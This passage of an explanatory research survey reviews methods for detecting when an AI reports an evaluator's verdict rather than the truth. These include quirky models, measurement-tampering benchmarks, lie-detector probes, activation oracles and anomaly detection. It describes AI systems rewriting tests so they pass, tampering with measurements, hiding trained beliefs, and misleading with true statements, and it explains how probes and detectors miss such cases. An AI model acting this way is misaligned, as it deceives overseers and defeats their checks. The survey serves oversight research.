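In either case, the testers need a way to learn the truth that User2 didn't have. They might cut the fruit open, read the true state of a simulated world from the program that runs it, or use an answer key. Such tests can't cover the cases that nobody can check, where people would most like to rely on the system. Researchers usually approximate these cases by using a weak evaluator who knows less than they do. They must then assume that a system that doesn't exploit the weak evaluator's mistakes wouldn't exploit their own.

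### What a toy testbed needs

Yudkowsky listed what a small experimental version of the strawberry problem should contain:

- a stand-in for User2 that sometimes makes mistakes in a regular way
- actions that let the AI press the labelling button directly
- new regularities in the stand-in's behaviour, or new ways to manipulate the button, that appear only in the test data

The last item imitates an AI that comes to understand User2, or becomes able to reach her button, only after training.

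### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true. For reviews, Bob's rule is to call a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues trained each of eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of this kind, producing 96 quirky models.

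They wanted to know whether a linear probe could still recover the right answer from a model's internal activity while the model was giving Bob's answer. They trained probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. Bob's prompts include cases where the two answers differ.

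The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on hard questions, and probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.53. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

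A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the results depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer when the prompt switched to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe was nearly as accurate as the best layer's on held-out questions of the kind used in training. Developers could apply this rule too, because it requires only questions whose answers they can already check.

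The results were less consistent across tasks and prompts. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on judging reviews but only 40% on science questions. With one base model, Mistral 7B, the average across all probing methods fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers varied the prompts' wording.

Two features of the design probably made the task easier than the real one. Each model also learned the correct answers for Alice on the same kind of question, so its training favored working out the truth, and it could switch to Bob's rule near the end. Training only on User2's verdicts might not favor working out the truth. Bob's rules are also very short, so the models could follow them without representing what anyone sees or believes.

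### Measurements that someone has tampered with

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied an evaluator that consists of several measurements. For example, a coding system judged by a set of tests could rewrite the tests so that they all pass. The researchers built four datasets, each with two parts. In the trusted part, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the desired outcome didn't happen. These cases are called *fake positives*. A detector trains on both parts but is given only the measurements. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

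One dataset turns the diamond vault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber take turns acting on the vault. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the code that reports shine and prints the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted programs are fake positives.

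| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | whether the diamond is still there | four methods did much better than simple baselines |
| Stories | whether an AI's plan will make a profit or only fool the auditor | the best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | whether a text met a certain condition before another model edited it | the best method helped but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
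| Code functions | whether a function is correct or only passes its tests | no method beat the simplest baselines |

The most useful method overall was looking for traces of failed tampering. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond and the shine measurement doesn't, one of them is probably wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where every measurement was positive. This method needs no true labels for the untrusted cases, but it depends on tampering sometimes failing. The careful thief from the 2021 report, who steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft, would leave no failed attempts to learn from.

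More worryingly, probes trained on the trusted stories scored clearly below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, so they ranked the fake successes above the real ones. Some feature must have been correlated with success in the trusted stories and with fakery in the untrusted ones. A developer who had checked these probes only on trusted stories would not have noticed the reversal.

Roger and colleagues point out that the datasets are simple and contain no attempts to avoid detection. They wrote or generated the tampering themselves, whereas an AI in training could learn which kinds of tampering a detector misses. In the text and code function datasets, failed tampering attempts also leave no strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think makes those two considerably less realistic. They still rate the vault programs as the least realistic of the four overall.

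Set against Yudkowsky's list, the two testbeds and Ward and colleagues' earlier experiment with number puzzles look like this:

| Testbed | Regular mistakes | The AI can influence its own label | New influence appears only at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | yes, from simple rules | no | no |
| Tampering datasets | yes | no, the researchers supplied the tampering | partly: it is missing from the trusted data but present in the untrusted training data |
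| Number puzzles with a faulty monitor | yes | yes, by replacing the test | no |

None of the three meets the last requirement in full. Researchers could add it to the number puzzles fairly easily by locking the test during training and letting the model edit the test only afterwards.

### Why a probe may track the evaluator

Most of these detectors rely on linear probes, so it matters what a probe learns when the truth and the evaluator's verdict agree. A probe takes the numbers h₁, …, h_d that one layer of a network produces for an input, and computes

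score = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the network as it is. A positive score means "true".

Suppose a network has one number for "this is a strawberry", which is 0 or 1, and another for "User2 would call this a strawberry", which is 0 or 2. The developers train a probe on equal numbers of real strawberries and lemons, all labelled correctly. Every strawberry gives (1, 2) and every lemon gives (0, 0), so either number is enough to tell them apart, as with the grasp and approval features in the robot-hand example.

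Developers usually add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among weights that separate the two groups, the penalty is then smallest when they are proportional to the size of each number, for example w = (1, 2). Without the constant, a strawberry scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a lemon scores 0, so the boundary lies at 2.5. A plastic fake with the numbers (0, 2) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as a strawberry.

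The probe made this mistake even though every training label was correct. It relied mostly on User2's verdict because the network happened to represent that verdict with larger numbers. Canavan and colleagues suggested a similar cause when a character's opinion misled their probes.

Some methods dispense with labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a probe both a statement and its negation and looks for weights that make this loss small:

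(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the statement and p⁻ is the probability it gives to the negation. The first term makes the two add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Consistency alone can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks User2's opinion, because both have a loss of zero, provided she never believes both a statement and its negation.

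In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and an earlier supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

Mallen and colleagues' results partly address this objection. In their quirky models, Contrast-Consistent Search rarely switched to tracking the model's output, although it recovered only 54% of the gap, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe. So training for consistency may tend to find the truth in some networks even though nothing in the loss requires it. However, the same method recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which removes much of the appeal of a method that doesn't need labels.

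### Lie detectors on newer models

Research in 2026 has tested probes on more capable models and harder cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes follow the truth or the beliefs of a character the model is playing. They had three language models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same character prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe can score well by recognising the character instead of whether the answer is true.

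A lie detector has to find cases where a model contradicts its own beliefs, so a tester needs to know what the model believes as well as what is true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two ways of producing such cases. One is to prompt the model to lie about a fact it otherwise gets right, and the other is to train it to hide something. The second is closer to the strawberry problem, where the reporter also acquires its false answers through training. It learns from User2 to call plastic fakes strawberries, even though its own model of the world represents them as plastic.

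The researchers trained 13 models of this kind from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, even though the user hasn't indicated a gender. It also writes in its reasoning that the user is female. Testers can use the translation and the reasoning as evidence about the belief without relying on the model's answer to a direct question.

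Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. They tested four detectors: two kinds of probe, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and another language model that reads the written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four tended to do better with more capable models, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. On trained lies, the median scores for the probes and the probability-based classifier fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, while the language model that reads the reasoning scored 0.82.

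That last figure is partly a product of the design, because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm what each model believed. They describe the underlying problem as a kind of circularity. Researchers can't show that a model secretly believes something unless they can already detect the belief in some setting, so the test would exclude any belief that left no trace. They also surveyed seven older families of models trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just produce the words.

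A well-known experiment reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. The original code had set the threshold for a flag incorrectly, and when the experiment was rerun with the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. For example, an AI that has swapped the fruit might say, "I bought a strawberry this morning and haven't left the room since." Both claims could be true, so a probe that checks for falsehood would not flag them.

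### Asking a second model to read the first

A probe answers one fixed question, such as "Is this statement true?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about a network's internal activity. An *activation oracle* receives a question in plain language together with activations, the numbers from inside the model under study. The researchers leave empty slots in the oracle's prompt and add the activations to its own internal activity at those positions, rescaled to a similar size:

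h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is an activation from the model under study, and h is the oracle's own activation in that slot.

The training data has about a million examples of three types. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions that the studied model had received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts the words before or after the activations. The word-prediction examples need no human judgements, so they can't introduce labelling errors, but the other two types need answers to be supplied.

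The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but has learned never to say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. In another, where the model follows a hidden coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a simpler method that didn't look inside the model worked better than the oracle. It had the model continue a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

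An oracle might reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and then answer as any reader of that text would. It would then be an evaluation simulator, and it would tell the developers nothing they couldn't learn by reading the text themselves. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles sometimes recovered information that wasn't in the text, but they usually failed to.

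Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. They also didn't test oracles trained on answers with systematic mistakes, which an oracle, like any other reporter, could learn to repeat.

### Detecting answers produced for unusual reasons

After its 2022 contest, Christiano's group turned to a different kind of test, which asks why a model gave its answer. The plan appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. For the vault, it has three steps:

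1. Collect cases where the predictor expects the cameras to show a diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, of why it makes this prediction. In a detailed physical model, the reason might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time.
3. When the predictor expects to see a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

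Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation, that the arrangement of atoms stayed the same, no longer applies. It also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a recording. The developers need only a set of cases in which nobody tampered, so they don't have to predict the trick or collect disagreement cases.

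This differs from looking for unusual inputs. A strawberry on a bright blue plate may be unlike anything in training, but if User2 presses the button because she sees a strawberry, her reason is normal. A good plastic fake on the usual pedestal looks ordinary, but if she presses the button for it, the reason is abnormal. A flag means only that something unusual happened inside the model, so someone would still have to find out what it was.

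The Alignment Research Center also proposed practice problems, one of which is close to the subject of evaluator predicates. When a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the language model writing the story may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and predict that the character doesn't know it. A good detector should distinguish these cases. In another problem, a robot in a small grid world can push rocks with the colour or weight of a diamond in front of cameras and onto a pressure plate. This would let the AI choose how to tamper, as Yudkowsky wanted. But the Center expects this case to be easy, because there is little reason for a simulator to be simpler to learn than a translator in such a small world.

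Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler form of anomaly detection on their quirky models. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these scores, and measured how far each new question's scores lay from its centre. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector was fitted without any examples of Bob. The detector measures only how unusual the scores are, so a model that reached a correct answer in an unfamiliar way could also trigger it. Developers would find it hard to choose a threshold for raising the alarm using only easy questions if honest answers to hard questions also look unusual.

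The full plan depends on explanations that nobody can yet produce for a large network. When the Alignment Research Center described the plan, it was dividing its research about equally between defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations, and using them to detect anomalies. It thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. The Center now describes its work as producing formal explanations of how networks behave. Its current goal is to predict a network's average output by analysing how the network works, and to do so more efficiently than random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. It has done little recent work on detecting anomalies because it expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

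### A procedure, and what a pass justifies

Until such explanations exist, developers have to combine disagreement cases with imperfect evidence from inside the network. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. **List the rival concepts.** For the strawberry, these include "looks like one through the webcam", "User2 would say so" and "presses the button".
2. **Build cases that separate each rival from the target concept**, and establish the truth by a route that the evaluator didn't have.
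3. **Keep whole kinds of mistake out of training.** If the system trained on plastic fakes, test it on wax ones. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this design for lie detectors, scoring each probe on kinds of lie that it didn't train on, although only one of its four models had data for all three held-out kinds.
4. **Match everything else.** Real and fake strawberries should appear in the same setting, so that a model can't succeed by recognising the setting.
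5. **Make every choice before looking at the results.** If developers use the disagreement cases to pick a layer, a threshold or a checkpoint, they need new cases for the final score.
6. **Report how often the system sides with the truth for each kind of mistake**, with an interval.
7. **Repeat the test** whenever the system becomes more capable or gains a new way to affect the evaluator.

Suppose a model correctly rejects all 200 wax strawberries in a test. The developers can then be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1.5% of similar wax strawberries. That may be good enough for sorting fruit, but not if another AI will search for fakes that the model accepts, because even a 1% failure rate would let about 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed.

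A system could also pass by telling the truth about every kind of fake in the test and following User2's verdict elsewhere. More behavioural tests would rule out more such systems, but not all of them, for much the same reason that error-free training labels could not in Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2. Evidence from inside the network could help, but Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Developers can therefore use a probe's alarm as a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the system learned "strawberry".
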